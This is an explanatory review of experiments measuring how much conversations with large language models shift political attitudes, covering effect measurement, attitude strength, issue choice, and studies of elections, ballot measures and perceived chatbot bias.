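# How the choice of issue and the strength of prior attitudes affect measured AI persuasion

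## What a persuasion experiment measures, and what the issue contributes

AI persuasion experiments measure how much people's attitudes change because of a conversation with a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that replies to users in text. Most of these attitudes are political, such as views on a tax, an immigration rule or a candidate. Researchers run these experiments because academics and policymakers fear that such systems could sway public opinion on a large scale. The size of the measured change depends partly on which issue the researchers have the AI argue about.

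### The standard design

A participant, usually someone who takes online surveys for a small fee, reads an issue stance, which is a statement of policy or belief such as "raise the minimum wage to $15". The participant rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100, and software then randomly assigns them to one of two groups. People in the treatment group chat with an AI instructed to argue for the stance, while people in the control group have a neutral conversation or none. Afterwards, everyone rates the stance again.

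*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 stances. Each participant drew a political issue at random, answered three questions about it on a 0–100 scale and explained their view in writing. The chat could run from two to ten turns and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

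The persuasive effect is a difference between groups:

*persuasive effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group*

A simple before-and-after comparison would be less trustworthy, because people also revise their ratings for reasons unrelated to the AI. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) had 1,265 people rate political statements on a five-point scale, read other people's responses and rate the statements again. Beliefs moved an average of 0.35 points toward the truth when one of those responses came from an AI and 0.1 points when all of them came from humans, so only the difference of 0.25 points can be attributed to the AI.

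What the control group does can also affect the measured persuasion. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted with the AI about travel. Six of the study's twelve topics concerned how people interact with chatbots, and just talking to one could plausibly change a person's views on those topics.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so researchers can compare them without the first rating. They collect it because adjusting for people's initial attitudes removes much of the noise, and because they can then check whether opponents of a stance respond differently from supporters.

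The headline figure is therefore an average over people and over the issue set, the collection of stances in the study. Issue sets differ widely. The first study in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used two issues, with the AI arguing for immigration and against the minimum wage. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 stances from the Hackenburg pool, chosen because they had shown high persuasion before. That suits a study of whether disclosing an AI's intent weakens its persuasion, because the study needs an effect large enough for a reduction to be visible. But the size of the effect on those 60 stances is a poor estimate of the effect on policy issues in general.

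### Units

Most of the studies in this report give shifts on the 0–100 scale in percentage points (pp). Some divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) does this for attitudes, subtracting the first rating from the second and dividing by the standard deviation of the first ratings. For petition signing, which has only two outcomes, the same study estimates the change in the probability of signing. Studies can also measure the share of people who support a policy, for instance by counting everyone above 50 as a supporter.

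An invented example shows how far these can differ. An AI argues for capping yearly rent increases at 3%. The control group ends at an average of 50 and the treatment group at 58, because the conversation moves every participant up by 8 points. Now suppose this happens in two publics, one where ratings form a bell curve around the middle and one where half the people are at 10 and half are at 90.

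| | Ratings cluster around 50 | Half at 10, half at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the 0–100 scale | 8 points | 8 points |
| Standard deviation of ratings | 20 | 40 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Share above 50, control group | 50% | 50% |
| Share above 50, treatment group | 66% | 50% |

With the same 8-point shift, the AI wins over 16% of the first public but nobody in the second, where opponents move from 10 to 18 and remain opponents. The standardized effect is also half as large in the second public, only because opinions there are further apart. Studies that report effects in standard deviations will therefore tend to show smaller effects on divided issues, even when the AI moves people equally far. Anyone comparing issues across studies first has to check which unit each study uses.

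Relative percentages can mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues describe an instruction to use facts and evidence as 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction, where the effects were 10.60 and 8.34 points. Results on short scales are also hard to convert to longer ones. The 0.25-point result in the experiment by Proma and colleagues would be about 6 points if their five-point scale were stretched to run from 0 to 100, but people may not use the two scales in the same way.

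### Attitude strength

A rating of 80 records a person's position but not how firmly they hold it, which psychologists call attitude strength. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, follow Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty's 1995 definition of a strong attitude as one that is durable (it resists persuasion and lasts) and impactful (it shapes what a person thinks and does). Howe and Krosnick's chapter *The Psychology of Public Opinion*, which draws on their 2017 review of the field, divides the same idea into four parts: resistance to change, stability over time, influence on thinking and influence on action.

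There is a catch in this definition. If "strong" means "resistant to change", then the sentence "strong attitudes resist persuasion" is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. The claim becomes testable only when researchers measure something else about the attitude beforehand and see whether it predicts resistance. The usual candidates, often loosely called the components of strength, include:

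- personal importance, or how much someone cares about the attitude, which tends to grow when the issue touches their interests, values or social group;
- certainty, or how sure they are of their view;
- knowledge, meaning the facts and experiences they can call to mind (how knowledgeable they *feel* is a separate matter, and the two often correlate weakly);
- extremity, the distance of the rating from the middle of the scale.

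Researchers also study how quickly an attitude comes to mind, how mixed a person's feelings are, and whether the person sees the issue as a moral one.

Two people can both rate a $15 minimum wage at 80 on a 0–100 scale but differ in how important the issue is to them, how certain they are and how much they know about it. One might run a restaurant's payroll, have argued about wages for years, be able to recite the research and be upset to lose the argument. The other might have seen a headline last week and thought the idea sounded fair. Their attitudes are equally extreme, because extremity is the rating's distance from the midpoint, which is 30 points for both. A study that collected only the rating would record no difference between them.

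One component of attitude strength can't substitute for the others. Tormala and Rucker report that correlations among the components tend to be modest, that statistical analyses show no single underlying trait, and that extremity is almost unrelated to knowledge. They therefore treat each component as a separate predictor of strength.

Stronger attitudes mostly resist persuasion better, as expected. In a 1996 study by John Bassili that Tormala and Rucker describe, people gave their views on employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, then heard counterarguments. Those with more extreme views changed their minds less. But William McGuire's work on "cultural truisms" in the 1960s found the opposite pattern. People agreed almost without reservation that, for example, one should brush one's teeth daily, but were easily persuaded otherwise because they had never had to defend the belief.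 *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field since 1995, reports that scholars once assumed nearly all persuasion techniques would work better on weak attitudes, but that recent research suggests some work better on strong ones. Whether a strong attitude resists persuasion may therefore depend on the kind of argument used.

Weak attitudes are also harder to measure well. Roberts (2017), in *Cognitive style, attitude importance and response quality*, notes that they are less coherent, change more easily and depend more on how survey questions are asked. On an issue that few people have thought about, ratings may therefore fluctuate even in the control group, and a study may need more participants to measure the effect as precisely.

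### Properties of the issue and properties of the person

Importance, certainty, knowledge and extremity describe one person's attitude. Other properties describe the issue.

Salience is an issue's prominence in public debate, and people easily confuse it with personal importance. Howe and Krosnick discuss the national importance the public assigns to an issue separately from the importance individuals attach to their own attitudes. The people who care most about an issue form its "issue public". Milk pricing, for example, has low salience in most countries but a small, intensely concerned issue public of dairy farmers.

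An issue is polarized when supporters of different parties have clearly different views on it. In the rent example, the split between the camps at 10 and 90 would count as polarization only if the camps lined up with parties, rather than each party containing both.

Baseline support is average agreement with a stance before anyone argues for it. For their first ten stances, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for moderate baseline support so that ratings had room to rise or fall.

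Issues also differ, on average, in how novel the AI's arguments are to participants. Most voters know the case for a presidential candidate, but hardly anyone knows the case for a rule on ships' ballast water. Novelty also depends on the person, since an argument that is familiar to an activist may be new to someone else. McGuire's truisms combined very high baseline support with very novel counterarguments, which is one reason baseline support by itself predicts little.

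A pattern across issues may not hold across people within an issue. An AI might persuade less on issues that participants care about more on average, even if the people who care most about each issue change their attitudes as much as everyone else. Caring would then be unlikely to explain the difference between issues, and a better candidate would be some other property of the issues that correlates with how much people care.

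### Moderation and causation

A moderator is a property of the issue or the person on which the size of the persuasive effect depends. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, define moderators in their own field as factors *associated* with changes in the size of a relationship, and the word deserves attention. Analysts typically look for moderation with an equation like this:

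*final rating = a + b·T + c·S + d·(T × S) + error*

Here *T* is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group, and *S* is the suspected moderator, such as personal importance. The persuasive effect among people with a given level of *S* is *b + d·S*. If *S* is personal importance and *d* is negative, the AI persuades people less the more they care about the issue.

Because software assigned *T* at random, *b + d·S* is a causal effect of the conversation at each level of *S*. The coefficient *d* compares that effect between people who care a lot and people who care a little. These groups also differ in many other ways, so *d* does not measure how the effect would change if someone made the second group care more.

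In *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, Visser and Krosnick found in three studies that people in early and late adulthood change their attitudes more readily than people in middle age. In three more studies, they found that importance, certainty and perceived knowledge peak in middle age. They suggest that these components of attitude strength may explain the difference in openness to change. They may be right, but any other characteristic of middle-aged people that makes them harder to persuade would produce the same correlation between firmness and resistance, even if firmness had no effect on resistance.

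Hackenburg and colleagues and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* both assigned issues to participants at random. This allows a fair comparison between, say, immigration and the minimum wage, but it cannot show which characteristics of an issue matter. Immigration, for example, has a history that has made it salient, polarized, morally charged and thoroughly familiar all at once in many countries. Hackenburg and colleagues also randomized the AI's instructions, so they can say that the instruction to use facts and evidence *caused* about 2.3 points of extra persuasion.

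Psychologists have randomized single components of attitude strength in the laboratory. Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment in which people imagined and drew themselves either in a car accident or on a disappointing vacation; those who drew the accident then rated traffic safety as more important. In an experiment in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, people who believed they had argued against a message felt surer of their own view when the message was labeled strong than when it was labeled weak, though their attitudes did not differ. Such methods could show how importance or certainty affects persuasion. But these laboratory changes differ greatly from the convictions people bring to a national election, which have built up over years and which researchers cannot randomly assign.

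### Twelve points and three points

In research published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots moved people further on a ballot measure than on a presidential race. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs rose by nearly 15 points among skeptics, and notes that the measure was less polarized than the presidential race. The two experiments also differed in their participants and in what those participants rated.

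Several things could lie behind the invented gap, alone or together:

- People have firmer views of the candidate, tied to their party, and such views resist persuasion.
- The chatbot had specific, unfamiliar evidence about ballast water and only well-worn points about the candidate. Better evidence would then narrow the gap, however firm the views.
- The candidate's supporters already sit near 100 and cannot rise much further, while ratings of the regulation start in the middle.
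- The researchers picked the regulation because it had moved people in an earlier test.
- The gap is partly chance. With 100 people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 25, the 95% confidence interval around the nine-point difference runs from about −1 to 19 before any adjustment for first ratings, so the chatbot might be equally persuasive on both.

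## The case that firm and partisan attitudes resist AI persuasion

A skeptic can accept the results of AI persuasion experiments and still doubt that chatbots could swing an election, because researchers may have mostly measured persuasion where it is easiest. A few minutes of fluent argument may be enough to persuade someone who has never thought about ballast water, since they have few reasons of their own to set against the AI's. A voter who has backed the same party for thirty years has plenty of reasons, knows the usual replies and can tell which side an argument comes from. An experiment that uses mostly low-stakes topics would therefore find a larger average effect than AI would have in the contests people worry about most.

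If firm and partisan attitudes resist AI persuasion, effects should be smaller on issues that are more salient, partisan and familiar. This idea is based on sixty years of public opinion research, nearly all of it about humans persuading humans.

### Opinions made up on the spot

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined the survey answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between surveys, with little overall trend in either direction. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, their answers matched about as well over four years as over two. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the answers should have matched less well over the longer period. Converse concluded that a minority held a stable opinion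 on that question and everyone else answered more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers "nonattitudes". Party loyalty was far more stable than opinion on any of the policies.

Random answers alone don't inflate a persuasive effect, because the control group gives them too. Skeptics argue that people without an attitude have nothing to defend, so the AI's arguments may be the only ones they have. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague survey questions would produce the same instability among people with real opinions. If Achen was right, fewer people lack attitudes than Converse thought, and people whose ratings fluctuate may still be hard to persuade.

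### Receiving a message and accepting it

John Zaller's 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, offers an account of how attention to politics affects persuasion. In Zaller's model, a message changes someone's opinion only if they receive it, meaning that they come across it and take it in, and then accept it:

*chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received*

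Attentive people receive more messages, but they are also better at noticing, and so rejecting, those that conflict with their values or come from the other side. An accepted message becomes a "consideration", Zaller's word for any reason that might tip a person one way or the other. When asked for an opinion, people average the considerations that come to mind.

Suppose a campaign attacks a proposed carbon tax. One listener is a well-informed partisan whose party supports the tax, and the other is a voter who pays little attention to politics.

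| | Well-informed partisan | Less attentive voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving an argument during the campaign | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of accepting it once received | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of change during the campaign | 9% | 10% |
| Chance of change in an experiment, where both receive it | 10% | 50% |

During the campaign, the more attentive and less attentive voters are about equally likely to change their minds, because the less attentive voter rarely hears the arguments. In an experiment, both have to read what the AI writes, so each argument is five times as likely to win over the less attentive voter as the more attentive one. Experiments may therefore overstate real-world persuasion most on obscure issues, where few people would ever come across the arguments.

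The number of considerations a person already has also matters. Suppose a person's rating is the percentage of their considerations that favor the tax, the AI makes ten arguments against it, and hearing an argument again doesn't change the rating. All ten arguments are new to the partisan, and to the less attentive voter when the tax is an obscure issue. When the tax has been in the news for months, the less attentive voter has already heard eight of the ten and about as many arguments for the tax, and has accepted half of those on each side.

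| | Considerations for / against | New arguments accepted | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 18 / 2 | 1 of 10 | 90 | 86 |
| Less attentive voter, obscure issue | 2 / 2 | 5 of 10 | 50 | 22 |
| Less attentive voter, familiar issue | 6 / 6 | 1 of 2 | 50 | 46 |

The partisan moves 4 points because they reject nearly everything. The less attentive voter also moves 4 points on the familiar issue, but because they have little left to learn. They have no party loyalty at stake and are as open-minded as before. A study that recorded only the ratings couldn't distinguish commitment from familiarity, even though an AI with truly new evidence should persuade people who are merely familiar with an issue and have little effect on committed partisans.

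### Campaigns before chatbots

In a 2018 meta-analysis, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled the results of 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They found two exceptions. Campaigns persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. They also did so when they reached people long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, though it later faded. Campaign contact worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to choose.

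Poor reception of campaign messages is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Zaller's model suggests that poor reception could produce a zero effect in the field even when attitudes aren't firm, since many people throw campaign mail away unread. But campaigns use much the same mail, calls and visits for ballot measures, and those campaigns had effects.

Broockman and Kalla's later work on the 2020 presidential election comes closer to separating the effects of commitment and familiarity. In survey experiments, where participants do see the message, information about Joe Biden moved people more than information about Donald Trump, whom they already knew more about. Because both candidates were in the same race, with the same party lines, partisanship alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

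### Three elections and a ballot measure

The most direct evidence on AI comes from four experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). For the US presidential race, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). Half then chose the policy issue that mattered most to their vote, and the other half chose the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most. Participants explained their choice in writing and had a three-round conversation with an AI randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. The AI received the participant's rating and written answers and could use web searches.

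The experiments on the 2025 Canadian federal election (1,530 people) and Polish presidential election (2,118 people) had a similar design, with only policy issues to choose from. Some of these participants talked to an AI with altered instructions, such as a ban on using facts. The main estimates below are for the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles whose AI had the standard instructions.

The fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelic drugs. The 501 participants rated their support for the measure from 0 to 100, and their rating determined which AIs they could talk to. Strong opponents (below 20) talked to either an AI arguing for a yes vote or a control AI. Strong supporters (above 80) talked to either an AI arguing for a no vote or a control AI. People in between talked to one of the two persuasive AIs.

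| Experiment | Groups compared | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| US president | pro-Trump AI and pro-Harris AI | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada | pro-Poilievre AI and pro-Carney AI | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland | pro-Nawrocki AI and pro-Trzaskowski AI | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts, people in between | yes AI and no AI | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Massachusetts, strong opponents | yes AI and control AI | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
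| Massachusetts, strong supporters | no AI and control AI | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The first four rows compare two AIs that argued for opposite sides, so each figure is roughly twice the effect of either AI alone. In Canada, for example, ratings moved 4.6 points toward Mark Carney after a conversation with the pro-Carney AI, and 5.2 points toward Pierre Poilievre after one with the pro-Poilievre AI. None of the election experiments had a neutral control group.

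Among the rows that compare opposed AIs, the effect on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure was nearly eight times the effect in the US presidential race. The ratio is smaller among opponents. Bailey and Torres report 3.9 points for likely Trump voters, while the figure for strong opponents of the psychedelics measure is 14.8 points, but only the second figure was measured against a control group.

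Stated vote choice also moved least in the US election. Talking to the pro-Harris AI instead of the pro-Trump AI raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points. The corresponding increases were 8.4 points for Carney in Canada and 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski in the first round of the Polish election.

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later. They estimate that about a third of the initial change in candidate preference remained, based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later one. A direct comparison of the two groups put the remaining effect at 26% of the original, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. No comparable follow-up exists for the ballot measure, so nobody knows whether its larger effect would have lasted better.

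### Why was the US presidential race different?

The AI moved people much less on the presidential race than on the psychedelics measure, which was less salient and less partisan. This is what the skeptic predicts. But Lin and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a topic, and the experiments differed in several other ways.

The 22.7-point figure excludes everyone who began near either end of the scale, while the US figure includes them. A person who starts at 100 for Trump can't move any further toward him, which limits the gap that two opposed AIs can create. The US rating also measured overall preference for a candidate, which depends on views about taxes, abortion, character and much else, while the AI concentrated on one issue or trait. A 20-point change in someone's view of Harris's tax policy might shift their overall preference by only 2 points. In Massachusetts, the conversation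 and the rating were about the same proposal.

The experiments also differed in how much the issues mattered to participants. In the presidential experiment, people discussed the issue or trait they had named as most important to their vote, while in Massachusetts everyone discussed the same measure, whether they cared about it or not. A referee of the paper raised the concern that people may hold their firmest opinions on their top issues. If so, the effect in the presidential experiment might have been larger with issues assigned at random.

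The Canadian and Polish results are harder for the skeptic to explain. Both countries' studies covered national elections with well-known parties and heavy news coverage, and participants again discussed their own top issue. The effects were still more than three times the American one. Part of this difference comes from the design, because half the American conversations were about personal qualities, which no Canadian or Polish participant discussed. The US regression results imply a gap between the opposed AIs of about 3.8 points in conversations about policy and 1.9 in those about personal qualities. In policy conversations alone, the Canadian and Polish effects were about 2.6 times the American effect.

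The published peer-review correspondence, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, contains two possible explanations for the remaining difference between countries. Lin and colleagues write that Americans had probably already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so further facts had less impact. This familiarity explanation fits Broockman and Kalla's 2020 result. A referee asked instead whether the countries differ in polarization, or whether persuasion works differently in two-party and multi-party systems. Data from only three countries can't distinguish between these possibilities.

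The pro-Carney and pro-Poilievre AIs moved people by similar amounts, which is weak evidence against a simple version of the familiarity explanation. Carney had never held elected office before 2025, while Poilievre had been in parliament for two decades. If people have more to learn about unfamiliar candidates, the pro-Carney AI might have had an advantage. The evidence is weak because either AI could discuss both men.

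The experiments with altered instructions offer some support for the explanation. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the opposed AIs fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. If an AI persuades mainly by presenting facts, it should have less effect on voters who already know them. But the US experiment had no such condition, so we can't tell from it whether the AI's facts were less effective there.

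In their replies to the referees, Lin and colleagues report that people more involved in politics consistently moved less, as Zaller's model would predict for an audience that has to read the message. The AI still had a significant effect on highly involved people. The researchers searched for moderators after collecting the data, so these analyses are exploratory, and involvement overlaps with knowledge, certainty and party loyalty. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor in Canada, and age was the strongest in Poland.

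Even the Massachusetts experiment suggests that ratings alone don't reliably predict resistance. Strong opponents and strong supporters both began within 20 points of an end of the scale, and the AI pushed each group away from its end, so both had room to move. Opponents moved 14.8 points and supporters 5.6. That difference is at the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may be partly chance. If it is real, something besides their ratings made supporters more resistant, perhaps greater knowledge or personal experience.

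### Debates on low-, medium- and high-strength topics

A better test would vary the strength of opinion within one experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which 900 Americans debated either another participant or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Each person argued a randomly assigned side of a randomly assigned topic, regardless of what they believed. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation to help tailor their arguments.

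The researchers began with 60 debate topics and had 60 US residents rate their own agreement with each, their knowledge of it and how debatable it was. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), describes the next steps. The researchers dropped the ten topics on which raters agreed with each other most, then the twenty hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining thirty by "strength" into three groups of ten. Examples are:

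- low strength: whether the penny should stay in circulation;
- medium strength: whether scientists should use animals for research;
- high strength: whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

Strength here means the average distance of the raters' answers from the neutral point, which this report calls extremity. The researchers did not sort the topics by how certain people were or how much they cared. The ratings also came from a separate group, so a participant could have a mild opinion on a high-strength topic.

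Salvi and colleagues measured agreement on a five-point scale before and after the debate and compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information about the participant. Across all topics, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of ending in greater agreement with the opponent by 81%. When it and the human differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. GPT-4 without personal information did not differ significantly from the human in any topic group.

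Personalized GPT-4 had a clear advantage on low- and medium-strength topics. On high-strength topics, its odds of being the more persuasive opponent were 64% higher, but this increase was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −15% to +216%). This result doesn't show that GPT-4 loses its edge once people hold strong opinions. Odds 64% higher mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive about 62% of the time, almost the same as the 64% across all topics, and the interval is so wide that the true advantage could be zero or much larger than the overall average. In the original preregistered analysis, which left out the debates between humans with personal information, GPT-4's advantage was significant at all three levels of topic strength.

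Comparing GPT-4 with human debaters could also hide an effect of attitude strength. If strong opinions make everyone harder to persuade, GPT-4 and humans might both achieve half as much on race in admissions as on the penny. GPT-4's relative advantage could then be the same on both topics, and this analysis would show no effect of strength. The skeptic's claim is about how far people move compared with a control group that hears no persuasion, and the experiment had no such group.

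### When people see the chatbot as partisan

The source of a message can be partisan, as well as the issue or the participant. In Zaller's model, people reject a message more readily when they recognize that it comes from the other side, but most Americans don't yet have a firm view about which side a chatbot is on.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether an LLM is less persuasive when people perceive it as politically biased. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject. The researchers chose six such beliefs that would not all suit one party, including that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that every job an immigrant takes is one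 fewer for a citizen.

Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and another quarter read that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. One of these groups also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from that party. All the information was true, but participants in these two groups saw only the information that linked ChatGPT to the opposing party.

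| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data favors the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning about bias made almost no difference, so the loss came from the message's partisan direction and not from general doubts about AI. The stronger partisan message also reduced the share of people who gave up the misconception altogether, from 34% to 22%.

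The true loss may be larger than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed at least moderately with a misconception, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without persuasion. If that accounts for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT's real effect was 1.0 points, and the 0.34-point loss is 34% of it.

The transcripts suggest that people who saw the strongest message resisted by writing more and arguing back more, rather than by tuning out. This looks like people defending their own side, as the skeptic expects on partisan issues, but a few sentences about the chatbot produced it on topics such as trade deficits.

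If partisan resistance were concentrated among committed partisans, the warning should have affected them most. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in its effect between strong and weak partisans, or between people who felt more and less hostile toward the other party. The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness whether or not the misconception matched the position of the person's own party, and its effect did not vary significantly with self-reported knowledge of the topic. The reduction was somewhat larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but that difference could also be due to chance.

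These comparisons show only whether the warning affected some people more than others, not whether strong partisans are harder to persuade in the first place or whether beliefs that match a party's position are harder to change. ChatGPT could persuade strong partisans less than other people under every condition, and the warning could still reduce its effect on both groups by the same amount.

However, the result affects how to interpret the other experiments. Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the AI was neutral. If voters had known that the chatbot was working for the Trump or Harris campaign, it might have moved opponents by less than 3.9 points. AI persuasion on a ballot measure could also weaken once a party adopts the measure.

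## The case that persuasion works about equally across issues and audiences

Many experiments with human-written messages have found that people on both sides of an issue move toward the argument by similar amounts. If firm and partisan attitudes blocked persuasion, committed opponents of a policy would barely respond to arguments for it, and some might become more opposed. If AI persuasion follows the pattern in these experiments, the choice of issue and audience matters much less than skeptics think.

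### Moving together and staying apart

Coppock (2021) named this pattern in *Persuasion in Parallel*. On a graph of average support with and without an argument, the lines for two opposed groups start at different heights but have the same slope.

In an invented example, Democrats and Republicans rate a proposal to raise the minimum wage, and any argument they read moves them 5 points toward its position.

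| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Both read an argument for the raise | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| Both read an argument against it | 65 | 25 | 40 |
| Democrats read the argument for, Republicans the argument against | 75 | 25 | 50 |

Everyone in the first two rows changed their rating, but a pollster who saw only the gap between the parties might conclude that nobody had. In the last row, the parties move further apart because they read different messages, even though Republicans and Democrats are equally persuadable. Lasting or growing disagreement is therefore no evidence of resistance to persuasion. To measure resistance, researchers have to give the same message to randomly chosen members of each party and compare them with a control group from the same party.

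Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments that push an attitude in a particular direction. It excludes "group cues", messages about who supports what. For example, learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats.

The strong form of this claim is that information has the same effect on everyone, though Coppock concedes that a large enough experiment will always find some difference. The weak form is that no group moves away from the position being argued for. A study's choice of issues and participants depends on whether the differences are small enough to ignore, which is a claim between these two.

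In one of Coppock's examples, people read a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat income tax. They then rated the idea from 1 to 7, as did a control group that hadn't read the op-ed.

| Sample | Effect on Republicans (standard error) | Effect on Democrats (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 860 workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.15) |
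| 518 policy professionals | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.20) |

Both parties moved toward the flat tax in both samples, and Coppock calls the effects qualitatively similar. But the Republicans on Mechanical Turk moved twice as far as the Democrats, and the standard errors imply that this is unlikely to be chance. The op-ed named its author as a Republican, so a group cue may explain part of the difference. The political scientist John Sides asks in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) whether persuasion still counts as parallel when one party moves two or three times as far as the other. A factor of two is a large difference when estimating how far an AI can move opinion.

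### Do people ever move the wrong way?

In a 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed. Psychologists call movement away from an argument "backlash". However, all the students read the same mixture, so there was no comparison group that had read something else.

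Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three experiments that randomly varied the evidence:

- On gun control, 2,122 Americans saw graphs linking strict gun laws to less gun violence, graphs linking them to more, or nothing. The experiment began about ten days after the June 2016 mass shooting in Orlando.
- On the minimum wage, 1,169 people watched two videos, which argued for a raise, against it, or one each way. A placebo group watched videos about mundane legal requirements.
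- On the death penalty, 686 people read two research reports, each of which found that it reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the evidence was inconclusive.

Of 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents, 23 were in the direction of the information, 11 were statistically significant, and none showed significant backlash. This supports the weak form of Coppock's claim, but that form would also hold for a group that ignored the evidence entirely.

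The death penalty experiment shows that people can accept the same evidence without changing their attitudes equally. The table compares people who read two reports in favor of deterrence with people who read two against it, using the corrected attitude figures from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

| Difference on a seven-point scale | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
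| Belief that it reduces crime | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| Support for it | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The reports changed supporters' and opponents' factual beliefs equally, but changed supporters' attitudes three times as much as opponents'. An experiment that measured only factual beliefs would have missed this difference. Opponents started near the bottom of the attitude scale, so they had plenty of room to move up. Many may oppose executions on moral grounds, and if so, evidence about deterrence would not affect their main reason.

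The appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* also divides participants by how important they said gun control was. Graphs that linked strict laws to more violence reduced support for such laws by 12 percentage points among people who cared little and 16 among those who cared moderately, but by only 1 among those who cared a lot. This fits the view that people are harder to persuade on issues they care about, although the first two estimates have standard errors of 6 points.

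Extremity had no such consistent pattern. In the minimum wage experiment, videos in favor of a raise increased the wage people wanted by $0.71 among those with extreme starting positions and by $1.73 among everyone else. Videos against a raise lowered it by $1.54 among those with extreme positions and by $1.01 among everyone else. People with extreme positions therefore moved less than others after videos in favor of a raise and, if anything, more after videos against one.

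Backlash seems possible on the issues people care about most. In *Confronting core issues*, researchers identified each participant's deeply held positions and had GPT-3 write arguments against them. Attitudes hardened only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. An AI that argues politely may persuade few people on such issues, but it probably won't harden their attitudes.

### The same experiment, 59 times

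Persuasion is hard to compare across studies with different participants, questions and messages. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) avoided this problem in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* by repeating one experiment during 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. Each week, they randomly assigned 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad. In total, they tested 49 campaign ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

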